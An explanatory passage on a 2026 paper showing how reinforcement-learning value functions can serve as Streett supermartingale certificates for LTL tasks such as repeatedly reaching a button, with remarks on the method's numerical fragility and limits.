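*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) connects certificates for endless tasks to ordinary reinforcement learning. It uses an earlier certificate, the Streett supermartingale, which proves that a run satisfies a formula with probability 1. For the task "keep returning to a button", the certificate is a non-negative function W that falls by at least ε on average at every step when the robot is not at a button. When the robot is at a button, W may rise by any amount. If the robot stayed away from buttons forever, W would have to keep falling by at least ε on average, which is impossible because W can't go below 0.

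Abate and colleagues prove that a value function can supply W. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step at a button, and V is the expected discounted reward of its policy. V rises on average as the robot approaches its next visit, so

W = 1/(1 − γ) − V

falls. This W is a valid certificate if the policy returns to a button with probability 1 and there is a limit H on the average time until the next visit. Similar rewards work for other LTL formulas, and the theorems cover continuous states. A designer could therefore evaluate a policy in the usual way and then check whether the result is a certificate.

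The check needs very accurate estimates of V. The proof guarantees an average fall of (1 − γ) · γᴴ⁻¹ per step, which is only 0.0037 when γ is 0.99 and H is 100. V can be as high as 100, and an error of 0.002 in each estimate could make a correct policy fail the check. Abate and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on finite grid worlds, where they could solve for the values directly. They confirmed the satisfaction probabilities with a separate program. These results don't show whether the method works with neural-network value functions.

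The certificate also proves only that a policy satisfies its formula with probability 1. If noise gives the robot any chance of entering blue, its policy has no such certificate for G ¬blue.
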